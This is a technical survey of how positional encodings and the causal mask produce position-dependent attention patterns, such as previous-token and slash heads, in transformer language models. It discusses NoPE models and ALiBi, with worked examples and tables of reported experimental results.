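# How positional encodings and the causal mask shape attention patterns in transformer language models

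## Attention, the causal mask and the ways of marking position

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark that has its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Components called attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's. In trained models, many heads draw mainly on tokens a short, fixed distance back, often the token immediately before.

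Other mechanisms depend on this preference for nearby tokens. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, analysed very small transformers and found "induction heads", which help a model pick up patterns from its prompt. An induction head needs another head in an earlier layer to copy information about the previous token to each token. Two parts of the design could make a head favour nearby tokens: the causal mask, which hides later tokens from earlier ones, and the positional encoding, which is any method of telling the model where a token is.

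### How a head arrives at its weights

The model first looks up each token's embedding, a vector stored in a learned table. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads in an attention layer work independently and that their outputs add up. Feed-forward layers sit between the attention layers and transform the vector at each position separately, so only the heads move information between positions.

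Write xᵢ for the residual stream at position i. A head multiplies xᵢ by three learned matrices, Q, K and V, to get a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The score that query position i gives to key position j is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length d (often 64 or 128):

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

The softmax then turns the scores of one query into weights. It takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights are positive and sum to 1. The head's output at position i is the weighted average of the value vectors, multiplied by one more learned matrix. The information in the output comes from the value vectors, and the queries and keys determine how much each position contributes.

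The causal mask changes the attention scores before the softmax. In training, the model predicts every next token of a text at once, and without a mask it could copy each answer from the following position. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the mask as an operation that keeps a score when j is at most i and replaces it with minus infinity otherwise. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so later tokens receive no weight.

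Take the four-token text "the cat sat down" and the query at "sat", position 3, with invented scores:

| Key | the | cat | sat | down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Score after the mask | 0 | 2 | 1 | −∞ |
| Exponential | 1.00 | 7.39 | 2.72 | 0 |
| Weight | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0 |

The exponentials sum to 11.11, and dividing each by that sum gives the last line. Without the mask, "down" would have received 0.64 of the attention and "cat" only 0.24.

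Boué (2025), in *Deep learning for pedestrians*, derives the same arrangement by starting from what a head's output should look like. The first token has no context, so its output is its own value with weight 1. The second token's output is a weighted average of two values, the third's of three, and so on. Stacked as rows, these weights form a matrix that is zero above the diagonal. The first row is the same whatever the head has learned, because its weights must sum to 1 and only one of them can be nonzero.

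The papers use different terms for the same numbers. Boué calls the numbers before the softmax "raw attention weights", while Cheng and colleagues call them "logits" and use "attention scores" for the numbers after it. Here, "score" means a number before the softmax and "weight" means a number after it.

Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores in a row. Adding 5 to all the visible scores in the table makes them 5, 7 and 6. This multiplies every exponential by e⁵, which cancels in the division, so the weights stay at 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. A key that scores 1 higher than another gets 2.72 times its weight, and a key that scores 2 higher gets 7.39 times its weight.

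Any part of a score that depends only on the query is such a constant, because it is the same for every key in the row. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) applies this to GPT-2, which adds a learned constant vector b to each key. This adds a term qᵢ · b to the score, but the term does not vary with j, so b has no effect on attention. For the same reason, if one row in a picture of a score matrix is brighter throughout than another, its query does not attend more strongly to anything. Scores can only be meaningfully compared within a row.

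### Why attention alone cannot tell word order

Suppose a model has neither a mask nor a positional encoding, and compare "dog bites man" with "man bites dog". In the first layer, the query at "bites" is scored against the same three keys in both sentences, so each key gets the same weight. The weighted average of the values is then also the same, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. This is equally true of the queries at "dog" and "man", so both sentences produce the same three output vectors in a different order.

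Adding layers does not help, because the feed-forward layers treat each position separately and the next attention layer again receives the same set of vectors, so the same argument applies at every layer. This property is called permutation equivariance, meaning that reordering the input tokens reorders the outputs in the same way but leaves them otherwise unchanged. Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019) accordingly treat the input to attention as a set rather than a sequence in *Transformer Dissection*.

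The causal mask breaks the symmetry. The token "bites" can attend to itself and "dog" in "dog bites man", but to itself and "man" in "man bites dog", so its output changes. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) credits Tsai and colleagues with the proof that causal attention is not permutation equivariant, and notes that a causal model could therefore work without positional encoding. The common statement in the literature that transformers are blind to order is thus strictly true only of models without a causal mask. The best-known example is BERT, Google's 2018 model, in which every token can attend to every other.

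### Three ways of adding position

Most models mark position explicitly instead of relying on the causal mask alone. The oldest method adds a position vector to each token's embedding before the first layer. The original transformer of 2017 used fixed vectors built from sines and cosines of different frequencies, whereas BERT and GPT-2 learn their vectors during training. Boué describes learned position vectors as a second lookup table, with one row for each position up to the longest text the model can handle and none for later positions.

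A second family of methods adds a number, or bias, to each attention score and leaves the embeddings unchanged. *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training* (Ke, He and Liu, 2020) describes the version in Google's T5. The model learns one number for each offset, the distance i − j between query and key, and uses the same number for all offsets beyond some limit. ALiBi subtracts a penalty proportional to the offset instead of learning the biases.

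Many current open models, including the Llama and Qwen families, use rotary encoding, or RoPE. It rotates pairs of coordinates in each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position. The dot product of a rotated query and a rotated key then depends on their positions only through the offset between them.

### Splitting a first-layer score into four parts

Added position vectors have an advantage for anyone who wants to study them: in the first layer, algebra can separate their effect from that of the tokens. Let eᵢ be the embedding of the token at position i and pᵢ the position vector, so that the first layer receives xᵢ = eᵢ + pᵢ. Let M stand for the product of Q and the transpose of K, divided by √d, so that the score is xᵢ M xⱼᵀ. Multiplying out gives the expansion that Ke and colleagues use:

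sᵢⱼ = eᵢ M eⱼᵀ + eᵢ M pⱼᵀ + pᵢ M eⱼᵀ + pᵢ M pⱼᵀ

| Part | Formula | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Token-to-token | eᵢ M eⱼᵀ | which two tokens meet, wherever they stand |
| Token-to-position | eᵢ M pⱼᵀ | the querying token and the place of the key |
| Position-to-token | pᵢ M eⱼᵀ | the place of the query and the token at the key |
| Position-to-position | pᵢ M pⱼᵀ | the two places, whatever tokens stand there |

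A head that prefers the previous token regardless of what it is should show that preference in the last part. The two mixed parts are harder to interpret. Ke and colleagues plotted all four for a trained BERT on a batch of sentences and found the mixed ones nearly uniform. They took this as a sign that a word has little to do with its absolute place in a text, and built a model without the mixed parts. It averaged 84.47 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, compared with 82.96 for their BERT baseline. The new model also had separate matrices for positions and a special rule for BERT's opening symbol, so removing the mixed parts may not explain the whole gain.

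*DeBERTa* (2020) makes the same four-way split for a model with relative positions, but disagrees with Ke and colleagues about one of the mixed parts. It argues that how strongly two words attend to each other depends on their distance as well as their contents. Ke and colleagues see no contradiction, since their finding concerns absolute positions. Both views can be right, because an adjective's attention to a noun may depend on how far away the noun is but not on whether the noun is the fortieth word of the text.

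The four-term expansion is exact for the simple layer above, but GPT-2 also rescales each vector before attention and adds a constant to each query, so Kamoda and colleagues get six terms. One of the extra terms depends on the key's position but not on the query, so it can raise or lower the attention score of a given position for all queries at once. The constant that GPT-2 adds to keys has already dropped out of the expansion.

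The expansion also does not apply to every encoding. In ALiBi, the positional part is the penalty, which is already separate from the rest of the attention score. A rotary model has no separate position-to-position part, because the rotation acts on the whole product of query and key. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) describes this as the difference between additive methods and a multiplicative one. A rotary head can still behave as if content did not matter, but only if its queries and keys hardly vary from token to token.

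### What a preference for near tokens looks like

An n-gram language model predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words. Svete and Cotterell (2024) prove in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* that a transformer can reproduce such a model with heads that attend at fixed offsets. If the model uses three preceding words, three heads are enough, each focused on one of them. The proof covers forms of attention that can give a key a weight of exactly zero. Ordinary softmax gives every visible key some weight, so a head that uses it can only approximate this focus.

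The position-to-position values form a square matrix, with queries as rows and keys as columns. If the values depend only on the offset between query and key, they are constant along each diagonal, and the matrix is called Toeplitz. A preference for nearby tokens appears as values that are high next to the main diagonal and fall with distance from it. A preference for exactly the previous token appears as high values on the diagonal just below the main one. A term that depends only on the key's position gives every cell in a column the same value.

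Adding position vectors does not force stripes to appear, so any stripes in a model with learned position vectors come from training. Ke and colleagues note that an n × n Toeplitz matrix has only 2n − 1 free values, one for each diagonal, and that products of position vectors fill a quite different space of matrices.

Wennberg and Henter (2021), in *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for this in BERT and its relatives. They took the dot product of every pair of position vectors and measured how much of the variance in the resulting matrix the best-fitting Toeplitz matrix could explain. In ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, this share rose from the first released version to the second, which had trained for longer. The versions whose matrices were closer to Toeplitz also tended to score better on language tests. Wennberg and Henter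 then replaced every token embedding with the average over the vocabulary and computed the attention scores that each of ALBERT's 12 first-layer heads would produce from position alone. These score matrices were also close to Toeplitz, and several heads had peaks at short distances.

To test how well an offset-only rule works by itself, they also removed ALBERT's position vectors and gave each head in each layer a smooth learned function of the offset. These functions had 2,160 parameters in total, compared with 65,536 for the position vectors. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 78.8 with no position information, 81.6 with the offset functions and 83.8 with the original position vectors. The offset functions recovered a little over half of the accuracy lost by removing the position vectors. They might have done better in a model trained with them from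 the start, since this ALBERT had learned its other parameters alongside position vectors. All of these models attend in both directions, so the results suggest what to look for in a causal model but don't establish that it is there.

### From striped scores to measured weights

Even when a head's scores are striped, its weights vary somewhat along each stripe, because later rows divide the attention among more keys. Suppose that position alone fixes the scores, with 1 at offset 0, 2 at offset 1, 0 at offset 2 and −1 at offset 3. The third row is then the row for "sat" worked out above. The previous token always has a score of 2, but its weight is 0.73 in the second row, 0.67 in the third and 0.64 in the fourth.

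In long texts this dilution is severe. If a row has 6,000 visible keys and every offset beyond 1 scores 0, the previous token's weight falls to about 0.001. To receive half of the attention when the other 5,999 keys have equal scores, the previous token would need a score about 8.7 higher than theirs, which is the natural logarithm of 5,999. A modest slope in the scores that is enough to favour the previous token in a short sentence is therefore far too small in a long document.

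To measure the preference in a trained model, researchers run the model on text and average the weights along a diagonal. For an offset Δ and a text of N tokens, they add up the weights that positions Δ + 1 to N give to the tokens Δ places before them, divide by N − Δ, and average the result over many texts. In the four-token example, this diagonal average at offset 1 is (0.73 + 0.67 + 0.64) / 3, or 0.68. A previous-token head is one whose largest diagonal average is at offset 1. A slash head, named after the slanting line in the picture, has a high diagonal average at some fixed offset.

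The threshold for a high diagonal average is a matter of choice. Cheng and colleagues set it at 0.1, using 500 texts cut to 6,000 tokens each. A head that spread its attention evenly over such texts would have a diagonal average of just over 0.001 at offset 1, so 0.1 marks a strong preference even though nine tenths of the attention may go elsewhere. They excluded positions 1 to 4 from the calculation because the first tokens of a text often receive very large weights regardless of what they are. Such a token, usually the very first, is called an attention sink.

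An average can also hide different behaviours. A value of 0.5 at offset 1 could come from a head that always gives half of its attention to the previous token, or from one that gives that token all of its attention half of the time, perhaps only inside words that the tokenizer has split. *WavePrune* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires the weight at the chosen offset to be close to 1 at nearly all positions in the text. The first head would meet this condition at no positions and the second at half of them, so neither would pass, though both averages are well above the threshold of 0.1.

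### Three kinds of evidence

A diagonal average is computed from attention maps, the tables of weights that a model produces on actual text. These maps show where attention went but not why. Neighbouring tokens in ordinary prose tend to be related, so a head that matches related words will often attend to the previous token without using position at all. To remove the effect of meaning, Cheng and colleagues repeated their measurement on strings of randomly chosen tokens, and the slash patterns persisted. A large weight also need not mean a large effect. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that the weights leave out the size of the vectors they multiply. A head can give most of its attention to a token with a tiny value vector and add almost nothing to the residual stream.

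Other studies analyze the model's learned parameters directly. Given GPT-2's position vectors and the matrices of a first-layer head, one can compute the position-to-position part of the attention score for every pair of positions without running the model. Kamoda and colleagues work this way, so their result does not depend on a choice of prompts. The method works best in the first layer, because in later layers the residual stream also contains the outputs of earlier layers, which vary with the text. Cheng and colleagues confine part of their analysis to the first layer for this reason. A pattern in one term may also have little effect on the score if the other terms are larger.

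The remaining approach is intervention, in which a researcher changes part of the model or its input and measures the effect. In the basic form Ferrando and colleagues describe, the researcher removes a token, or adds noise to it, and records how much the probability of the predicted word changes. Researchers can do the same to a head, or to the positional signal while leaving the tokens unchanged. If a head stops finding the previous token once its position information is removed, it was relying on that information. Neither an attention map nor a parameter matrix can show this. But Kamoda and colleagues object that the researcher has to choose the texts and the components to alter. The finding may not extend beyond those choices. Removing a component can also put the model in a state that never arose in training, which may account for some of the effect.

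## What the causal mask does with no positional encoding

Removing the positional encoding from a trained model leaves the other parameters tuned to a signal that is no longer there. Training a model without the encoding from the start avoids this problem. Researchers call such a model NoPE ("no positional encoding"). The causal mask is its only source of information about word order.

### How well such models predict text

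Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained language models of four sizes on an excerpt of the Pile, a large collection of English text. At each size, they trained one model without a positional encoding and three with different encodings. The table gives each model's perplexity on held-out text, which is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

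| Parameters | No encoding | Learned vectors | Sine and cosine vectors | ALiBi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 22.15 | 22.04 | 21.49 | 19.94 |
| 350 million | 16.87 | 16.84 | 16.58 | 15.66 |
| 760 million | 14.29 | 14.21 | 14.04 | 13.53 |
| 1.3 billion | 13.10 | 13.05 | 12.93 | 12.51 |

At 1.3 billion parameters, the NoPE model's perplexity was 0.05 worse than that of the model with learned position vectors, a difference of only 0.004 in loss. It was 0.59 worse than ALiBi's, or about 0.05 in loss, and for the smallest models the gap to ALiBi was 2.21. In a second experiment, which used a 247-million-parameter model and Wikipedia articles, perplexity was 20.97 with NoPE and 20.42 with learned vectors. Haviv and colleagues note that changing the random seed can move perplexity by up to 0.9 in a similar setting. But the NoPE models were slightly worse in every comparison, so chance is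 unlikely to be the whole explanation.

To check that the mask was responsible, they also trained a BERT-style model, which has no causal mask and predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. Its perplexity was 147.18 without a positional encoding and 4.06 with learned position vectors.

In another test, researchers shuffled the words before a randomly chosen token and measured a NoPE model's loss on only that token. The loss rose from about 4 to about 11, so the model uses word order. The size of the increase is harder to interpret because shuffled text is unlike the training data, and a model could do badly on it for several reasons.

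Haviv and colleagues then used probes to look for position information inside the 1.3-billion-parameter models. A probe is a small network trained to predict some property from a model's internal vectors, while the model itself stays fixed. They trained a separate probe for each layer to predict a token's position, from 0 to 1,023. At the input to the NoPE model, the probe did no better than guessing. Within four layers, the average error had fallen below the error on the ALiBi model, and by the middle layers the probes were about as accurate as on the model with learned vectors. The error grew again in the last layers, and the predictions were less precise for tokens later in the text.

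These probes show that the residual stream contains information about absolute position, but not that any head uses it. Haviv and colleagues conjectured that causal attention lets a model estimate how many tokens come before each token, but they did not work out the mechanism.

### Diluting a marker on the first token

An attention head can encode position without a positional encoding by giving every visible token the same score. The causal mask lets query i attend to i tokens, so the softmax gives each a weight of 1/i. Suppose the first token's value vector has a 1 in some coordinate where every other token's has a 0. The head's output in that coordinate is then 1/i, and later layers can compute the position from it. In "the cat sat down", the four outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and they would be the same whatever words followed "the".

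Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that the first layer of a NoPE model can, with suitable parameters, recover every token's absolute position. Their inputs begin with a special start token, which can serve as the marker. They also prove that all later layers can then implement a relative encoding, in which the score is the sum of a part that depends on content and a part that depends only on the offset. For example, if the query contains −i and 1 and the key contains 1 and j, their dot product is j − i. This is the negative of the offset i − j, so nearer tokens score higher. ALiBi adds the same kind of penalty directly.

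The marker is essential to this method. Yin, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *StableMask* that identical input vectors produce identical outputs, because the attention weights in each row sum to 1. Their argument concerns models with relative encodings such as ALiBi and RoPE, but it applies equally to NoPE. A NoPE model therefore cannot determine position in a text that consists of one word repeated many times with no start token.

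The signal also weakens quickly. Between positions 1 and 2, 1/i changes by 0.5, but between positions 500 and 501 it changes by only 0.000004. To single out the previous token at position 500, a head must depend on later layers to recover that difference. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) therefore argues that an output of 1/i is weaker than the ways a model with position vectors can use position. The two theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them.

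The number of visible tokens also matters in models with a positional encoding. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) traces part of the absolute position information in rotary models to the effect of this number on the softmax denominator.

### Position in the size of a head's output

Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, describe a positional signal that needs neither a marker nor training. They analysed a model with GPT-2's dimensions and random initial parameters. These parameters are so small that the attention scores have a standard deviation of only about 0.09, so the attention weights are nearly equal and the head's output at position i is close to a plain average of i value vectors.

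If the value vectors are independent and random, their coordinates partly cancel when averaged, and averaging more vectors cancels more. The variance of the output's coordinates at position i is therefore proportional to 1/i. At position 100, the variance is a hundredth of its value at position 1, so the output vector is about a tenth as long. In BERT, every output averages over the whole text, so the variance is the same everywhere and contains no information about position.

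To test this, Chi and colleagues fed random vectors into a frozen, untrained model and trained a probe to predict each vector's position among 512. Always guessing the middle would give an average error of 128. The probe could predict position from the model's outputs, and it was more accurate when the model had more layers.

This signal can survive into the next layer, even though GPT-2 rescales every vector to a standard size before attention. Chi and colleagues show that the variance of a single coordinate still depends on position after the rescaling, unless two quantities in their formula happen to be equal.

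Chi and colleagues also checked a fully trained NoPE model. In its lowest layer, attention was still spread almost evenly, and the variance fell with position much as predicted. Higher layers departed from the prediction, which they attribute to those layers relying more on meaning. Their derivation assumes that all tokens are different and unrelated. Real text repeats words, and repeated vectors don't cancel, so the variance should fall more slowly than 1/i. In Yin and colleagues' case of identical inputs, it would not fall at all.

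### Why neighbouring outputs resemble each other

A third signal is the similarity between outputs at different positions. A head with equal scores averages the first 99 value vectors at position 99 and the first 100 at position 100. These two averages share 99 terms, so they must be very similar, while the averages at positions 1 and 100 share only one term.

The similarity is easy to calculate if the value vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, which is nearly true of random vectors with many coordinates. Let oᵢ be the average of the first i vectors, and let j be an earlier position:

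- The dot product of oᵢ and oⱼ is j/(ij), or 1/i, because they share j terms.
- The lengths of the two vectors are 1/√i and 1/√j.
- The cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by both lengths, is √(j/i).

For position 100 this gives a similarity of 0.995 with position 99, 0.71 with position 50 and 0.10 with position 1.

*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* tests for this pattern in actual models. For each position, it compares all pairs of positions up to that point. The adjacency probability score is the share of these pairs in which the position nearer to the current one has the more similar vector. Vectors in no particular order score about 0.5. The experiments used six-layer NoPE models with 10.6 million parameters and four tasks on strings of digits, such as adding two numbers or reversing a string. The table gives the range of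 average scores over the four tasks.

| | Token embeddings | After layer 1 | After layer 3 | After layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.47–0.49 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| After training | 0.48–0.58 | 0.80–0.95 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.76–0.85 |

For one string in the reversal task, the embeddings scored 0.39 before training and 0.54 after it, and every later layer scored at least 0.84, so one layer of causal attention is enough to produce the pattern. The pattern is present before training, and training weakens it, most in the later layers.

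The pattern depends on fairly even attention weights. With initial parameters ten times larger than usual, the score after the first layer was only 0.55. Larger parameters produce larger differences between attention scores, so most of each query's attention weight falls on a few tokens. Neighbouring outputs may then have little in common.

The study also found that the variance Chi and colleagues identified was a less reliable guide to order than this signal in most of the trained layers. In nearly all layers, a probe predicted position best from a vector's cosine similarity to the last vector in the text. But neither signal gave the exact position, and some of the models still solved their tasks perfectly, so these models probably also use something else.

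The two studies got different results for untrained models. Chi and colleagues could read position directly from the outputs, but in the later study a probe on the full output vectors did worst of all. That study trained its probes on the digits 5 to 9 and tested how well they predicted positions in strings of the digits 0 to 4. This may explain the difference, because a probe that had learned anything about particular digits would fail that test.

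### Whether the mask alone favours near keys

Similar vectors do not always have high scores. In the example above, the dot product of oᵢ with any earlier oⱼ is 1/i, whatever j is. If a head in the next layer used these vectors unchanged as queries and keys, it would give every earlier token the same score. The preference for near tokens appears only after dividing by the vectors' lengths, which reduces the scores of early tokens more because their outputs are longer.

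Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Behind RoPE* that, in the second layer of a simplified transformer, the scores between each query and its visible keys rise steadily from the first token to the query's own position. The model has no learned parameters or feed-forward layers, but it rescales each vector to length 1 before attention. Its input vectors are either independent or all equally similar to one another, so they contain no information about order.

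The proof also shows that, for keys before the query, the score is the product of one factor that depends on the query's position and another that depends on the key's. The keys therefore have the same order of scores for every query, with later keys scoring higher. The mask hides everything after the query, so the latest visible keys are also the nearest, but this is not really a preference for short distances. Kim and colleagues found that these scores varied greatly along the diagonals, whereas in a relative encoding they are constant along each diagonal. The pattern also lacked the symmetry typical of absolute position vectors.

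For independent inputs, the effect in the second layer is very small. With a query at position 50, Kim and colleagues' formula gives a score of 0.034 to the previous token and 0.018 to the first. The previous token therefore gets about 1.6 percent more weight than the first token and almost exactly the same weight as the token before it, which is far from enough to make a previous-token head. In their simulations with 50 tokens, the pattern grew clearer in the third and fourth layers. It became weaker when they replaced their simplified rescaling with standard layer normalisation, which makes the differences between scores larger and the softmax sharper.

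They then trained a NoPE model with 1.5 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of web text and measured its scores on the first 50 tokens of 1,000 documents. The token embeddings were nearly at right angles, so the theory predicted only a faint pattern in the second layer, but the actual pattern was much stronger. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the learned parameters, which amplify the slope the mask provides.

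This is good but incomplete evidence that a trained model builds on what the mask supplies. The measurements are averages over all heads in a layer, so they do not show whether any one head prefers the previous token. The first feed-forward layer also reversed the pattern and the next normalisation restored it, and Kim and colleagues cannot explain either change. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* argues that over many layers the mask biases attention the other way, toward early tokens.

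### What trained heads do

Kazemnejad and colleagues compared attention in trained NoPE models with attention in models that have a positional encoding. They gave both models the same inputs, measured the difference in attention weights between every head in one and every head in the other, and kept the smallest difference in each layer. The NoPE model was most similar to a model with T5's learned biases, which depend only on the offset, and least similar to models with rotary encoding or sine and cosine vectors.

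This result is compatible with Haviv and colleagues' finding of absolute position in NoPE models, because they probed the residual stream, while the comparison used attention weights. A model could store absolute positions and use them to compute offsets, according to Kazemnejad and colleagues' second theorem. A weakness of the comparison is that two layers count as similar if they have a single pair of similar heads, however different the other heads are.

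On addition problems with the working written out, the NoPE models attended mostly to tokens either near the query or far from it, as did the T5-style model. The ALiBi model strongly favoured near tokens.

Kazemnejad and colleagues mainly studied whether models can handle longer inputs than those in training. They trained models of about 107 million parameters on ten tasks, typically with up to 20 items, and tested them on up to 40. The NoPE models had the best average rank. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* objects that the models with position vectors had never encountered the vectors for later positions. It finds, both in theory and in experiments, that those models are more capable than NoPE when training covers all the vectors. NoPE's advantage is also limited in ordinary text. In *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position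 Encoding* (2024), a 1.1-billion-parameter NoPE model had higher perplexity on texts longer than its training length of 2,048 tokens. What such a model learns about position therefore depends partly on the lengths it has seen.

Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, directly compared heads trained with and without position vectors. They used the lag curve, a method from memory research in which psychologists ask people to recall a list of words and record how far apart in the list successively recalled words were. Mistry and colleagues prompted transformers with 500 common tokens in random order, followed by an exact repetition. They took the attention scores from each token in the second copy to the tokens in the first and sorted them by lag, the distance from that token's own earlier occurrence. Averaging over ten random orders reduced the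 influence of meaning.

A peak at lag +1 means that the head attends to the token that came next last time, as an induction head does. A curve that rises steadily toward higher lags means that the head prefers more recent tokens. To measure this rise without the peak, they left out all lags between −50 and +50 and fitted a straight line to the rest. They did this for five versions of GPT-2 small, each trained from the start on Wikipedia articles with its position vectors multiplied by a different constant:

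| Multiplier | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 19.8 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 19.7 | 19.8 |
| Heads with their peak at lag +1 | 6 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 13 |
| Average slope of those heads | 0 | 0.0034 | 0.0029 | 0.0045 | 0.0053 |

A slope of 0.0029 per token adds up to 0.58 over 200 tokens, so when two tokens are that far apart, the more recent one gets about 1.8 times the weight of the other. Without position vectors the slope was zero, yet the model predicted text just as well. Similar perplexity therefore doesn't show that two models attend in similar ways.

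To be counted as an induction head, a head needed its highest score at lag +1 among the 21 lags from −10 to +10. If the peaks fell at random, about 7 of the model's 144 heads would pass, and 4 heads in the standard version passed before training. The six heads that passed in the version without position vectors may therefore not be induction heads. Several other heads in that version showed a weak preference for recent tokens, and Mistry and colleagues suggest that the causal mask could explain it.

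The near absence of induction heads is more informative. Induction heads depend on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, and this small NoPE model may not have formed a strong previous-token head. GPT-2's heads can combine the mask with position vectors. The lag curve cannot show whether the NoPE model formed such a head, because it covers only tokens at least 200 places behind the query. Checking would require the average attention along the offset-1 diagonal for each head in the NoPE model.

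## A fixed linear penalty on distance: ALiBi

With only the causal mask, any preference for near tokens must be learned during training. ALiBi, short for "attention with linear biases", builds the preference into every head before training starts. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) proposed it in *Train Short, Test Long* as a replacement for position vectors. The best-known model that uses it is BLOOM, a 2022 multilingual model with up to 176 billion parameters.

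### The formula and its slopes

ALiBi subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to the offset:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d − m(i − j)

The slope m is a positive number that differs between heads and stays fixed throughout training. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256. With n heads, the first slope is 2^(−8/n), and each later slope is the previous one multiplied by the same number, so 16 heads have slopes from 0.71 to 1/256. Press and colleagues chose this series after trying about ten sets by hand. The best sets had slopes between 0 and 1, with more of them close to 0.

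The first part of the formula is the content score, since the model adds no position vectors to the embeddings. Suppose that all keys have the same content score. The exponential for a key at offset Δ is then proportional to e^(−mΔ), so each step back multiplies the weight by r = e^(−m). In a long text the series 1 + r + r² + … adds up to 1/(1 − r), and dividing by this sum gives the weights:

- The key at offset Δ gets (1 − r) · r^Δ.
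- The nearest n tokens, including the query's own, together get 1 − e^(−mn).

At slope 1/2, r is 0.61. The query's own token gets 39 percent of the weight, the previous token gets 24 percent, and the nearest five tokens together get 92 percent. At slope 1/256, the query's own token gets only 0.4 percent, and the nearest 256 tokens together get 63 percent.

Lengthening the text barely changes these weights, because distant keys add almost nothing to the sum. The previous token's weight is 0.24 whether the text has 100 tokens or 100,000.

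With equal content scores, the heads with slopes 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have diagonal averages at offset 1 of about 0.24, 0.17 and 0.10. All three reach the threshold of 0.1 that Cheng and colleagues use for slash heads. But none is a previous-token head, because offset 0 scores higher than offset 1 by the slope m. To become one, a head must learn to give the query's own token a lower content score. In the first layer, it could do this by learning a low score for any token paired with itself. If that reduced the attention on the query's own token to zero, the previous token's weight at slope 1/2 would rise to 0.39.

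### How much content can overcome

A key at offset Δ gets the same weight as the query's own token only if its content score is higher by mΔ. The table shows mΔ at three distances, and the number of tokens that together hold 90 percent of the weight when content scores are equal.

| Slope | Tokens holding 90% of the weight | Advantage needed at offset 10 | At offset 100 | At offset 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
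| 1/2 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| 1/8 | 19 | 1.25 | 12.5 | 125 |
| 1/32 | 74 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 31 |
| 1/256 | 590 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 3.9 |

In a head with slope 1/2, a relevant token ten places back can still compete with nearer ones. At 100 places back, its score before the penalty would have to be 50 higher to compete, which means an exponential about 5 × 10²¹ times as large. The head can therefore select by content only within a short stretch of recent text.

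A key needs a larger advantage to dominate the row than to match one other token. To get half of all the weight, it needs an advantage of about mΔ − ln(1 − r) over the other keys. At offset 100 this comes to 51 for slope 1/2 and 5.9 for slope 1/256. Of the 5.9, only 0.4 offsets the penalty, and the rest is needed to outweigh several hundred other keys. The heads with the smallest slopes can therefore select a token by its content from hundreds of positions back almost as easily as from nearby.

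### A penalty on distance is a bonus for later keys

The penalty appears to require a comparison between the positions of query and key, but it does not. Multiplying out gives

−m(i − j) = mj − mi

The term mi is the same for every key in the row, so it cancels in the softmax. Subtracting m(i − j) therefore gives the same weights as adding mj, a bonus that depends only on the key's position.

Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026) note in *When Attention Goes Blind* that a widely used implementation of BLOOM adds mj, the slope times the key's position, instead of subtracting the distance penalty. For a query at position 4 and a slope of 1/2, subtracting the penalty changes the scores of keys 1 to 4 by −1.5, −1, −0.5 and 0, while adding mj changes them by 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. Every key's score is 2 higher in the second version, so with equal content scores both versions give attention weights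 of 0.10, 0.17, 0.28 and 0.46.

The causal mask turns this bonus into a preference for near tokens, as it does with the rising key scores in Kim and colleagues' simplified model. Among the keys a query can see, the one at its own position has the highest bonus, and the one just before it has the next highest. Without the mask, the last token of the text would have the highest bonus for every query.

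A bonus g(j) that depends on the key's position j gives the same preference at every query position only if it is linear. For a query at position i, the previous token's weight is e^(g(i−1) − g(i)) times that of the query's own token, and this ratio is the same for all queries only if g rises by the same amount at each step. A model with learned position vectors can therefore imitate ALiBi by learning a term that rises linearly with the key's position. GPT-2's first layer contains roughly such a term.

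### Tests on longer texts

Press and colleagues designed ALiBi to let models train on short texts, which takes less compute, and then work on long ones. They trained versions of a 247-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, 512 tokens at a time, varying only the positional encoding. The table shows perplexity on validation text cut into blocks of different lengths.

| Tokens per block | Sine and cosine vectors | Rotary | T5's learned biases | ALiBi |
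|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 20.05 | 20.07 | 19.65 | 19.73 |
| 1,012 | 43.54 | 21.37 | 18.79 | 18.73 |
| 2,512 | 132.41 | 31.58 | 20.41 | 18.41 |
| 12,512 | 373.17 | 69.70 | 64.94 | 18.31 |

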